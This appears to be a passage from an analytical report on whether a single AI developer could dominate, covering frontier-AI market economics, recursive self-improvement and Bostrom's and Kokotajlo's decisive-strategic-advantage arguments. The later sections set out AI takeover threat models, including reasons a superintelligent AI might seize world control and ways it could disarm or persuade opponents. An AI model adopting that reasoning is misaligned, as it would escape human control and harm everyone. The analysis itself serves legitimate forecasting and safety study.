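How far revenue falls depends on how similar the products are. If they are identical and both developers have spare capacity, each gains by undercutting the other until the price covers only the cost of serving, and neither recovers any of its training costs. Economists call this Bertrand competition, and Korinek and Vipra thought the market of 2024 was close to it. But lower prices can attract more use. A developer that cuts its price by a third and sells twice as much will bring in a third more revenue, though it will also spend twice as much on serving.

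In the last row, both survive because B accepts being behind. Followers can reach a given level of ability later and more cheaply, so they need a smaller share of the market. However, a developer that survives this way isn't competing for first place.

Developers also partly choose their fixed costs, and a larger market gives each of them a reason to spend more. If revenue doubled to $500 billion and the leading developers responded by spending $200 billion each, the market could still support only two. Growth in AI sales may therefore pay for larger projects rather than more projects.

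### What the main developers earned and spent

Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, less than a third of the company's compute spending in the first half of the year went to serving customers. The table gives the figures, some of which are estimates.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
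|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| Cost of serving customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Compute for training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Share of revenue left after serving costs | 12% | 85% |

Revenue grew 14-fold and compute for research and training about fivefold, so for this company and this year, the market grew faster than the fixed cost. The revenue left after serving costs was at most 2.3 times that compute bill, so by Forethought's rule, a second developer with the same bill could have covered it with half of that revenue. But subtracting sales partners' fees and marketing lowers the ratio to at most 1.8, and half would then not cover the bill, even before researchers' salaries.

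Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that in the next quarter, revenue rose from $11.56 billion to $16.96 billion, but an operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of $567 million. These figures imply that operating costs rose by about 65 percent and revenue by 47 percent. One quarter proves little, but the company has also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals alone will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the capacity arrives, or about one and a half times Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter pace.

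OpenAI is further from covering its costs. Jin reports in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* that the company had an operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter, or 109 percent of revenue on its adjusted measure. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's adjusted margin for the quarter was positive 11 percent. Together, the two companies took in about $27 billion and spent about $36 billion. At their average cost, that revenue would cover 1.5 developers. On the adjusted measure, customers were paying all of Anthropic's costs and slightly less than half of OpenAI's.

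This comparison is rough, since each company decides what to leave out of its adjusted results. Claims about annual revenue are even less reliable. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, reports that OpenAI put its annualized revenue at about $50 billion in October, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before. Quarterly sales of $10 billion fit the lower figure much better.

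### Prices and financing

Prices have been falling. Anthropic said its Opus 5.5 model, released in September 2026, cost about 40 percent less per task than Opus 5 because it was both lower priced and more efficient. Jin reports that OpenAI has cut the prices of its latest models to win business customers. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) describes a new model, GPT-6.1 Terra, that costs half as much as two others in its range.

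Price cuts have not yet led to the ruinous competition of the $180 billion example. Anthropic said that it preserved its margins when it made the September cuts, and in the first half of the year it kept 85 cents of each dollar after serving costs. This is probably because computing power is scarce. Anthropic has had more demand than it could serve, so it gains little by undercutting its rivals. The shortage also weakens the natural monopoly argument for now, because the cost of an additional unit is not constant. When Anthropic runs short, it buys short-term compute at a higher price, and customers it cannot serve may go to a competitor. Both effects will fade if the capacity that developers have ordered arrives faster than demand grows.

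Until revenue covers costs, the number of developers depends on investors. Before the recent boom in fundraising, tmychow argued in *The Intelligence Consolidation* that the capital required would force most developers out. The argument starts from GPT-4's training cost of about $63 million and assumes that a leading training run in 2028 will cost 300 times as much, or $19 billion. A data center that can finish such a run in three months and lasts four years can do 16 of them, which puts its cost at up to $304 billion, or $152 billion with a lower estimate of the costs other than chips. Even the lower figure would have used up all of Microsoft's cash and a year of its free cash flow.

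Independent developers can now raise sums of this size. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). A private sale of shares brought in another $26 billion. Mowshowitz calculated that the company already had $131 billion on hand. Developers can also rent data centers and pay over several years, as Anthropic mostly does.

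Investors may not keep providing this much money. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) described a worldwide fall in AI stocks that October, as investors doubted that spending on data centers would pay off quickly enough. Meta was still trying to raise up to $95 billion, and SpaceX had agreed to lease $40 billion of chips and servers. A loss of confidence would hurt OpenAI more than Google or Meta, which can pay for AI with advertising revenue.

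### Entry, exit and shared investors

Elon Musk's xAI showed in 2024 that a newcomer with enough money could still reach the frontier. Its Grok-2 model ranked third on the leaderboard Korinek and Vipra used, 17 months after the company was founded. In the same year, three smaller developers largely stopped competing independently. Microsoft hired most of Inflection AI's staff and paid $650 million for a license, and Amazon and Google made similar deals with Adept and Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of staying at the frontier was an important reason.

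The company now called SpaceXAI has since agreed to rent Nvidia chips to Anthropic, one of its rivals, for up to $120.5 billion, or about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. A developer that can earn more by renting out its chips than by using them has a reason to stop competing. But SpaceXAI could take the chips back, since either side may cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027.

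Many investors support several developers at once. Sequoia Capital has invested in OpenAI, xAI and at least five other AI companies, according to tmychow, who suspects that such investors don't know who will win. Chip and cloud companies have another motive. A chip seller is in a weaker position with only one large customer, so it has a reason to help keep several developers in business. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC all invested in Anthropic in November 2026. Microsoft and Nvidia had also invested in OpenAI, and Google sells its own Gemini models.

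These investments can keep more developers in business while making them less independent of one another. A shareholder in two rivals gains little from a price war between them, but may have little influence over either company. For example, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by strategic business partners.

Control over supplies and sales may matter more. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with it. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* reports that these three companies increasingly regard Anthropic as a competitor and have been unwilling to supply all the capacity it needs, which raises its costs. Korinek and Vipra had warned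 of this kind of pressure. OpenAI has depended more on a single supplier. Capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which relies on leaked financial statements, reports that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs for 2025 went to Microsoft. Anthropic has reduced its dependence on any one supplier by using four kinds of chips, made by or for Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD.

### What antitrust law can prevent

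In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. That July, American, British and European competition authorities issued a joint statement on concentrated control of inputs and on partnerships that might harm competition. Google and Microsoft were still able to buy more of Anthropic in 2026.

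Forethought counts antitrust law among the reasons to expect more than one project. Antitrust law is a good reason to doubt that the leader could buy its competitors, but a weaker reason to expect them to survive if they run out of money. Authorities can block a merger or an exclusive contract, but they cannot make customers or investors pay for a second developer. American law does not forbid a monopoly that a company wins by offering a better product, and authorities may even let the leader buy a rival that would otherwise close. Merger control is also harder to apply when a large company takes over a developer's staff and technology without formally buying it, as happened in the Inflection deal.

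Korinek and Vipra suggest measures that would help smaller developers survive. Common technical standards would let business customers switch between models more easily, and rules against discrimination could stop a cloud company from favoring its own model. Such measures increase the share of sales a rival can win, but they reduce the cost of training only where the authorities also require companies to share data or research.

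### A market leader and a sole developer

The developer with the largest sales is not a sole developer if a competitor has a comparable product. At the end of 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft, both using OpenAI's models, together had 69 percent of the generative AI market. Anthropic's sales passed OpenAI's in 2026, which was possible because Anthropic had survived for years with a small share.

tmychow uses the longer history of the chip industry as evidence for consolidation. Intel had 80 to 90 percent of the computer processor market within ten years of IBM choosing its chips for the first IBM PC. AMD won about a quarter of the market in the mid-2000s, lost nearly all of it by 2015 and then recovered. Intel was dominant for decades without becoming the only maker. Chip manufacturing has consolidated further. 26 companies could make the advanced chips of the early 2000s, but only three could make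 those of 2020. According to tmychow, only TSMC is now at the frontier. It still has only about 67 percent of the global market, because many customers do not need the most advanced chips.

The same could happen in AI, with one developer at the frontier and many somewhat behind it. Consumers may speed this up, since they tend to stay with one chatbot as they do with one search engine. Software developers switch more often. tmychow found that a typical model stayed among the five most used for only three weeks on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models.

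A developer can also stay in business without making money from its models. Meta gave away its Llama models because doing so did little harm to its main business, advertising. A large company might keep paying for a frontier project to avoid depending on a competitor.

Governments have even less need for commercial revenue. The United States set aside more than $50 billion for its chip industry in 2022 and the European Union €43 billion in 2023, and one Chinese state-backed fund was worth $47.5 billion. This money was for chips, not AI models, but it can make compute easier to get. A government that considered frontier AI essential to its defense could pay for a whole project. The $100 billion a year in the example is about 0.3 percent of the US economy and 0.5 percent of China's. So even if the market could support only one developer, a second might survive in a rival country.

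Governments can also support a second developer at home. Forethought mentions defense contracts and public-private partnerships as alternatives to merging the projects. Armed forces already spread orders among aircraft makers, partly to avoid depending on one. They could buy AI the same way, though they would pay for some of the training twice.

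## Whether automated AI research would widen the leader's lead

Several developers can stay near the frontier if they all have the money for staff and chips. But a developer whose AI systems did most of its research might pull away from equally rich rivals. Better AI would speed up its research, which would produce better AI, and a small lead might grow with each cycle. How much it would grow depends on how one measures a lead and how much of the speed-up the rivals share.

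### How the feedback loop works

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe a loop in which researchers use AI to find better algorithms. Those algorithms yield a more capable model from the same computing power, and that model helps find the next algorithms.

This loop does not guarantee that progress will keep speeding up, because discoveries tend to get harder as the easy ones run out. Cunningham and colleagues state the condition in terms of elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1 percent. Progress accelerates without any extra staff or chips if

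a + b·c > 1

Here, *a* is the effect of past algorithmic progress on the rate of new discoveries, *b* is the effect of AI capability on that rate, and *c* is the effect of better algorithms on capability. If the total is 1.2, a 10 percent improvement in algorithms raises the rate of discovery by about 12 percent, and growth accelerates. If the total is 0.8, the same improvement raises the rate by only about 8 percent, and growth slows unless the developer adds people or chips.

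Any step that AI cannot speed up weakens the loop. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the slowest step at Anthropic. If AI makes 80 percent of the work ten times faster and the rest stays at the old speed, the whole job becomes only about 3.6 times faster. Computing power for experiments is another limit. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research and development compute for experiments and 10 percent for final training runs. Even with more AI researchers, experiments would still have to wait for chips.

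The length of a development cycle matters too. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which an improvement speeds up research only once it is part of a finished successor system. A reproduction number compares the strength of this feedback loop with the rate at which research gets harder. The effect of an improvement grows from cycle to cycle if the number is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. If the number is 2 and a cycle takes six months, the effect can at most double every six months, however many researchers the developer has.

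### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate by rearranging their condition as a product:

return to research × research effort gained per unit of capability × capability gained per unit of algorithmic efficiency > 1

They assumed that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which makes the return to research 1. The last factor is about 6.5 when they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Acceleration therefore sustains itself if the middle factor is at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional ECI point makes research at least 15 percent more productive.

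The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which is 9 percent per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated their gain, but they also expect the gain per point to be rising.

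Their conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. The estimates they cite for yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency range from 1.5-fold, for small training runs, to tenfold. With tenfold growth and the other values unchanged, the threshold drops to about 7 percent, and the engineers' 9 percent would exceed it. But technical workers whom METR surveyed reported gains of only 1.4-fold to twofold, or 2 to 4 percent per point. With those gains, the loop would have to be about 3.5 to 7 times stronger to reach the original threshold.

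In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (September 2026), the futurist Ramez Naam estimated that the feedback loop of AI speeding up AI research would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. His estimate overlaps with the result from METR's survey, so the disagreement may be largely about how much AI helps researchers today.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, were more optimistic about the strength of the loop, but they considered a later stage, when AI has automated AI research. They argued that the feedback could then overcome diminishing returns, so a loop that is too weak today could become strong enough when AI takes over the remaining human tasks.

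Even a weak loop can shorten the time to superintelligence. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, the reproduction number never reaches 1, but AI assistance still cuts that time from about 96 years to about 74. He chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism, not as a forecast.

### A constant lead in time and a growing gap in capability

A fixed lead in time produces a larger capability gap when capability grows faster. For two developers on the same path, the capability ratio is 2^(lead ÷ doubling time), so a three-month lead makes the leader 1.19 times as capable if capability doubles every year and eight times as capable if it doubles every month. In both cases, the follower needs three months to reach the leader's current level.

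Automating AI research could widen the leader's lead. In Transformer's news article *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of Forethought suggests that fewer than a hundred top human researchers may be behind the biggest innovations in AI today. A company with AI systems as good as those researchers could run thousands or millions of copies. If this made research ten times faster, and the leader got there three months before the follower, the leader would make 30 months of progress at the old pace before the follower sped up too. The follower would then be 30 months behind at the old pace, but could cover that distance in three months at the new one.

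This is one way small differences in technical skill could turn into large differences in power, as Cunningham and colleagues warn. It also limits how long the leader's advantage lasts, because if an obstacle stops the leader's progress, the follower will catch up three months later. The leader would be far ahead for a brief period, and whether it could make that superiority permanent is a separate question.

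The gap may also open in some fields before others. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is most likely to come first in tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics. The leader's AI could then be far better than its rivals' at writing software but only about as good at running a factory.

### Kokotajlo's model of hoarded innovations

A common argument against a runaway leader is that it would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, answered with a simple model:

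1. Each project discovers ideas at its own rate.
2. It chooses whether to publish an idea or keep it secret.
3. It can use all its own ideas and all the ideas that others publish.

For example, suppose ten projects start level. The leader discovers 12 ideas a year and publishes none. Each of the other nine discovers 10, publishes 8 and keeps 2. After five years, they have the following:

| | Leader | Each follower |
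|---|---|---|
| Published ideas | 360 | 360 |
| Its own secret ideas | 60 | 10 |
| Total it can use | 420 | 370 |

The leader discovered only 60 of the world's 510 ideas, or 12 percent, but it can use more of them than any rival. Its lead over each follower grows by 10 ideas a year. Kokotajlo added that the gap would grow faster if projects with more ideas also did research faster.

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo later explained that his argument had mistaken a lead in ideas for a lead in time. In the example, the follower gains 74 ideas a year, so it takes about eight months to close the 50-idea gap. If everyone's research becomes ten times faster, the follower gains 740 ideas a year and closes the same gap in 25 days. The leader now adds 100 ideas a year to its lead, but it would take four and a half years at the new pace to regain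 an eight-month lead.

Kokotajlo compared the projects to two identical cars that enter a highway three seconds apart. If each project relies on its own discoveries, the distance between the cars grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as if a strong wind provided 90 percent of the acceleration and pushed both cars equally. The leader's distance ahead then grows slightly, but its lead in time shrinks dramatically.

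A leader keeps a three-month lead only if it already works at the speed the follower will reach three months from now. If the pace of research doubles every six months, the leader must be about 41 percent faster than the follower today. If it is only 5 percent faster, its lead will shrink toward about two weeks.

The lead could still grow despite the correction. Kokotajlo still thought that a company with about 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough of an advantage to take over the world. He also listed forces that could help a leader, such as its appeal to talented staff and investors, data from more users, and lobbying for rules that keep competitors out.

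### Leaks, sales and alliances

Hoarding ideas helps the leader only if they stay secret. Kokotajlo expected research to speed up much more than leaks and spying would, because companies would still employ people and use much the same internet. He noted that the Soviet Union had spies in the American atomic bomb project but still needed four more years to build its own bomb. This argument applies better to know-how than to finished models. A spy who stole bomb plans still had to find uranium and build factories, but a thief who copied the leader's model could run it on any suitable chips. If that model did the leader's research, the thief would get the automated researchers too.

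A project that keeps its ideas to itself may also lose the income it needs to stay ahead. Kokotajlo replied that AI companies can go years without a profit, and cited DeepMind, which was losing about a billion dollars a year at the time. He thought a leader could survive for about five years on money from investors, a parent company or a government.

The sums are now much larger, and a company with Anthropic's spending commitments could hardly stop selling for five years. Cunningham and colleagues describe a second feedback loop, in which better AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips and data. A leader that sells nothing gives up that revenue, and in a fast-growing industry its existing investors may soon be unable to match what competitors earn. A government could avoid the problem by taxing the growing industry to pay for a secret project.

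A company can also sell access to a model without revealing how the model was made, just as search companies have long kept their ranking methods private. This protects the leader's income and most of its secrets, though rivals can still train their own models on the model's answers.

The followers could also share their ideas with one another. In the example, the nine followers know 450 different ideas between them, 30 more than the leader. If they also stopped publishing, the leader would gain only the 12 new ideas a year that it discovers itself. Kokotajlo doubted that such an alliance would form, because he thought AI progress depended mostly on a few exceptional people talking face to face. His reason is less convincing now that experiments use so much compute. If AI systems did the research, allies could combine their chips without moving any researchers.

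Kokotajlo also said a successful alliance would simply be another project. This is a fair point about whether one project will dominate, but it means the original leader could lose its place.

Hoarding improvements may even slow the leader down. Burtsev extended his model to several laboratories that use one another's improvements. Suppose that, in each cycle, an improvement at one of two laboratories leads to 0.7 units of further improvement there and, if the two share their work, 0.4 units at the other.

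| Exchange between the laboratories | Reproduction number for the pair |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7 |
| In both directions | 1.1 |
| Only from the follower to the leader | 0.7 |

When the two laboratories share ideas with each other, each unit of improvement leads to 1.1 units in the next cycle, so progress is self-amplifying, which neither laboratory could achieve alone. If the leader takes ideas but shares none, the follower's work still helps the leader, but the leader's work no longer helps the follower. The leader then pulls further ahead, though both progress more slowly than they would if both shared.

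Burtsev's scenarios show the same effect. When laboratories are closed, the one that starts with the strongest internal loop gradually pulls away from the others, and going from human-level AI to superintelligence takes about six years. With open exchange, it takes less than three years, even though he assumed 20 percent less research effort. These figures depend on rates of exchange that nobody has measured, so they do not show that openness would be faster in practice.

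### More compute and a private best model

A leader with more compute can run more AI researchers and more experiments. Suppose that, in the example with automated researchers, the leader's research becomes ten times faster, while the follower's becomes only eight times faster because it has fewer chips. The follower's lag is almost four months when it automates its research and nearly seven months a year later. In this case, the lead itself grows because the follower no longer progresses as fast as the leader did at the same stage.

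Doubling the number of AI researchers will probably not double the speed of research. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam reviewed experiments in which many AI agents worked in parallel. More agents could solve many problems sooner, but the benefit often fell off quickly on harder problems. He acknowledged that the data were limited. If this pattern holds for AI research, a leader with more chips may gain more from running additional experiments than from adding agents to the same problem.

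Compute can also protect a leader whose ideas leak. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that many recent algorithms help most in very large training runs. As an extreme case, they consider a formula in which algorithmic progress helps only as far as compute has kept up with it:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Suppose both are 100 for the leader, and the follower steals the leader's algorithms but has only 25 units of compute. The leader's capability is 10,000 and the follower's is 625, a ratio of 16. If the algorithms worked equally well at any scale, the ratio would be only 4. Under this formula, the leader also couldn't benefit from better algorithms until it had more chips.

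Whether the leader sells its best model affects how much of the speed-up rivals share. If it does, other developers' engineers may use the model for their own research, as may chip designers and academics whose work eventually helps everyone. In Kokotajlo's comparison, the leader has turned part of its engine, which moves only itself, into wind, which moves its rivals too. If the leader keeps the model internal for three months, its researchers have better tools than anyone else's during that time.

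The top ECI score rises by about 3.6 points in three months. At the earlier figure of 9 percent per point, a model that is three months newer would make research an estimated 37 percent more productive, or 17 percent if the engineers' total gain was twofold instead of fourfold. An advantage of this size could help a leader keep its lead, though more productive researchers do not necessarily make discoveries faster by the same percentage.

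Holding back the best model also prevents rivals from distilling it. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, distillation can help a smaller company as much as having several times the compute. But a developer that is only a few weeks ahead cannot hold back its best model for three months without offering customers something worse than its competitors do. A company would find it easier to keep its best model private if it were already well ahead or did not need the sales.

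### Signs of acceleration

The strongest evidence that AI is already speeding up its own development is a METR report on Anthropic, quoted in the November 2026 blog post *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* METR found that Anthropic's progress accelerated in late 2025 and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. It guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. Outsiders cannot check the result because METR relied on non-public data and on Anthropic's own capability index.

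Woodhouse, in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming*, reports that Anthropic has acknowledged that its pace could be twice that of 2024 and 2025. He thinks this would largely meet the company's own definition of recursive self-improvement. But the acknowledgment doesn't establish that the pace has doubled and stayed there. Even a sustained doubling would not prove that self-improvement can keep accelerating on its own, because the company is also adding staff and chips.

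The METR report weakens Naam's argument that there was no sign yet of faster progress, but his other arguments do not depend on that one. According to the same November post, he noted that OpenAI's data showed AI automating only short pieces of research, and that each further improvement should cost more than the last. The post also describes an analysis by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who accept that progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress requires more research spending than before. Rising costs would slow the leader first, while followers could still use cheaper discoveries that the leader had already made public.

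The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects a more sudden change. The post quotes his argument that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI has recently become very good at, where persistence turns up many overlooked improvements. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a famous open problem in 88 hours. If AI became good at AI research as suddenly, a developer that reached that point a few months early could gain a very large lead before anyone else reached it.

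Several forecasters have shortened their timelines since the METR report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi writes that Paul Christiano, who had argued that new technologies usually spread widely, now sees a potential takeover by AI systems within six to 12 months. Zvi puts the chance that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat below 50 percent and worries that some people are overreacting. He points out that past measurements are noisy and that small changes in an exponential trend can change the forecast date a lot.

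None of this shows that Anthropic's lead is growing. If Anthropic moved twice as fast as OpenAI for three months, its lead would grow by three months of progress at OpenAI's pace. Yet OpenAI took only eight days to match Anthropic's record ECI score of November 2026. OpenAI has probably sped up too, and the two companies may be accelerating at nearly the same rate. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding AI grew 100-fold in the six months before July 2026.

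Even internal scores might not immediately show whether one developer has begun to pull ahead with an unreleased model. In Burtsev's model, a developer whose reproduction number has just passed 1 looks at first like one that is merely making fast progress. Burtsev would tell the two apart by measuring whether each improvement makes the next one easier, but developers have not published the data this requires.

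## When a lead becomes enough to overpower everyone else

Even if automated research put one developer far ahead in capability, its rivals could still respond with their money, armies and allies. Anyone who forecasts one dominant project must therefore explain how large a lead it would take to outweigh all of these.

### What counts as decisive

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a decisive strategic advantage as one large enough, in technology and other respects, for its holder to achieve complete world domination. Market dominance gives a company much less power than this. A company with nearly all the world's AI sales would still depend on chips, electricity and legal protection, and a government could tax it, break it up or seize it.

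Military superiority may also not be enough. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, cites Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq as wars that the United States failed to win despite being far stronger. In Afghanistan and Iraq, however, American-led forces overthrew the government within about two months and failed only afterward, so these wars are better evidence that a country is hard to rule than that it is hard to defeat. Mateusz also mentions North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal, whose few inhabitants have driven off visitors with Stone Age weapons. But outsiders have had little to gain there and have not wanted to use much force, so the island has stayed independent more because they held back than because they were unable to conquer it.

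A project might want to stop other countries from building advanced AI without wanting to rule them. It would have to find and disable their computers, perhaps repeatedly, but it would not have to govern them. Kokotajlo thought a human project with a decisive advantage might help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorized projects instead of taking over the world.

A decisive strategic advantage also differs from a singleton. A project or country with such an advantage may never use it, and countries could form a singleton by agreement without any of them having one. In his 2005 note, Bostrom suggested that a singleton formed early enough could prevent a single state or group from gaining a decisive technological advantage and using it to harm everyone else.

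### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom first considers how far apart competing projects usually are. He looks at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to develop.

| Technology | First | Second | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
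| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

Bostrom calls these lags very approximate, and some depend on what counts as catching up. The 36-month lag for the fusion bomb matches the first Soviet two-stage bomb, tested in November 1955. The Soviet fusion test of 1953 used a weaker design. The one-month lag in human spaceflight counts an American flight that did not reach orbit. The first American orbited the Earth ten months after the first Soviet cosmonaut did.

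Six races between two superpowers are a small sample, and all six required new hardware. Bostrom thought mathematical inventions and large software projects might be better comparisons for AI, but found their typical lags harder to measure. The apparent leader in a field may also be behind a secret project. For example, British government cryptographers discovered two of the main ideas of public-key cryptography years before academics published them in 1976 and 1978.

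He then compares the lags with the length of the takeoff. A takeoff of days or weeks would leave time for only one project, and one of decades would leave time for several. In between, the outcome depends on when progress speeds up. Suppose an AI needs nine months to get from human level to the crossover, where its own work drives most of its improvement, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. A leader that starts six months early will finish in month 12, and its rival will reach the crossover in month 15. The leader finishes before the rival's crossover whenever

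lead > time from crossover to superintelligence

In this example, any lead of more than three months is enough. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, which would be enough. Recent top models have held first place for a median of seven weeks, which would be too short, because a rival that far behind would have passed the crossover about six weeks before the leader finished.

The argument also assumes that followers cannot copy the leader. Bostrom compares a close follower to a cyclist sheltered from the wind by the rider ahead. A project that falls too far back may no longer be able to use the leader's discoveries, just as the cyclist would lose the shelter. An AI might also keep secrets better than a company does, since it has no unhappy employees for competitors to hire or bribe. So far, followers about half a year behind have continued to adopt the leaders' methods, so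 any lead that prevents copying must be longer than that.

Bostrom's chapter gives the least support for the step from superintelligence to power. In his example of a six-month lead, he simply states that the leader would have a decisive advantage and could disable its competitors. In the next chapter, he points out that slightly better brains let humans dominate other animals. But by his own account, humans took tens of thousands of years to spread across most of the globe. The comparison is better evidence that a superintelligence would eventually dominate than that it could do so in three months.

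### Why an AI might act where a government would not

Bostrom gives five reasons why human organizations might not use a decisive advantage to create a singleton, and argues that each could be weaker for a superintelligent AI:

- People usually value additional resources less as they get more of them. A state will not risk all its territory for a 10 percent chance of ten times as much, although the expected amount is the same. An AI that valued every unit equally would take the gamble at 11 percent.
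- People often follow moral rules, settle for a good enough result or act out a social role. An AI might do none of these.
- Revolutions often disappoint the people who start them, so leaders hesitate to take unprecedented steps. A superintelligence might be able to predict the result better.
- Conspirators have to fear one another. If 60 members of a group of 100 take power, 35 of them could then exclude the other 25, and 20 could later exclude 15. A single unified AI does not have this problem.
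- World conquest by nuclear war would have had an almost unthinkable cost. A much more advanced power might disarm its opponents without killing anyone, or persuade their populations to disarm voluntarily.

The first two reasons depend on what the AI wants, and Bostrom claims only that its preferences need not resemble ours. The other three also affect human leaders with a superintelligence working for them. With its advice, they would face less uncertainty and lower costs. If AI systems replaced their soldiers and officials, they would also have fewer accomplices to fear. Governments' past restraint is therefore a weak guide to what they would do if they had such systems.

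### The Industrial Revolution at higher speed

Kokotajlo tried to show that a lead could be decisive even without a sudden takeoff. He had heard Christiano say that AI would bring something like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. Many people with similar views concluded that no project would get far enough ahead to overpower the others. Kokotajlo accepted the forecast for the sake of argument and still saw at least a 30 percent chance that one project could gain a decisive advantage.

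He claims that on several occasions in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the whole world of 30 years earlier. To express this, he borrows the Elo ratings used in chess, where a difference of *d* points gives the stronger side this chance of winning:

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

On the Elo scale, a side with a 400-point advantage has about a 91 percent chance of winning. Kokotajlo guessed that the Germany of 1939 was about 400 points stronger than the entire world of around 1910. His evidence is mostly about weapons. For example, iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. In a dogfight between planes built 30 years apart, the newer planes could keep shooting down the older ones until they ran out of ammunition.

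These examples show that newer weapons win battles, but conquering the world also takes soldiers, supplies and long occupations. Kokotajlo was fairly confident of the claim, though he noted he was not a historian. He acknowledged that no country had ever been 30 years ahead of all its peers, because several great powers always stayed close enough to keep one another in check. Britain passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled the blueprints out. He thought an AI project could keep its secrets much better than a whole economy.

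The next step is a conversion:

equivalent lead = actual lead × speed-up

If history runs 10 times faster, a 30-year lead shrinks to three years, and if it runs 100 times faster, to about four months. Kokotajlo gets this conversion right but makes a mistake in his closing scenario, where he equates a six-month lead with 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. At the same speeds, six months is equivalent to 5 to 50 years, and it reaches 30 years only if progress is at least 60 times faster.

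| Actual lead | At 10 times the speed | At 60 times | At 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven weeks | 1.3 years | 8 years | 13 years |
| Six months | 5 years | 30 years | 50 years |
| Seven months | 6 years | 35 years | 58 years |
| Three years | 30 years | 180 years | 300 years |

Once the mistake is corrected, a six-month lead falls short of his own standard over more than half the range of speeds he considers. A seven-week lead would meet it only if progress were more than 200 times faster. The mistake does not affect his scenario of a three-year lead.

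In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate what a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had dug in, and the American-led coalition had roughly as many troops and tanks. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. However, the ground war followed more than five weeks of bombing, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons and no major power fighting on its side.

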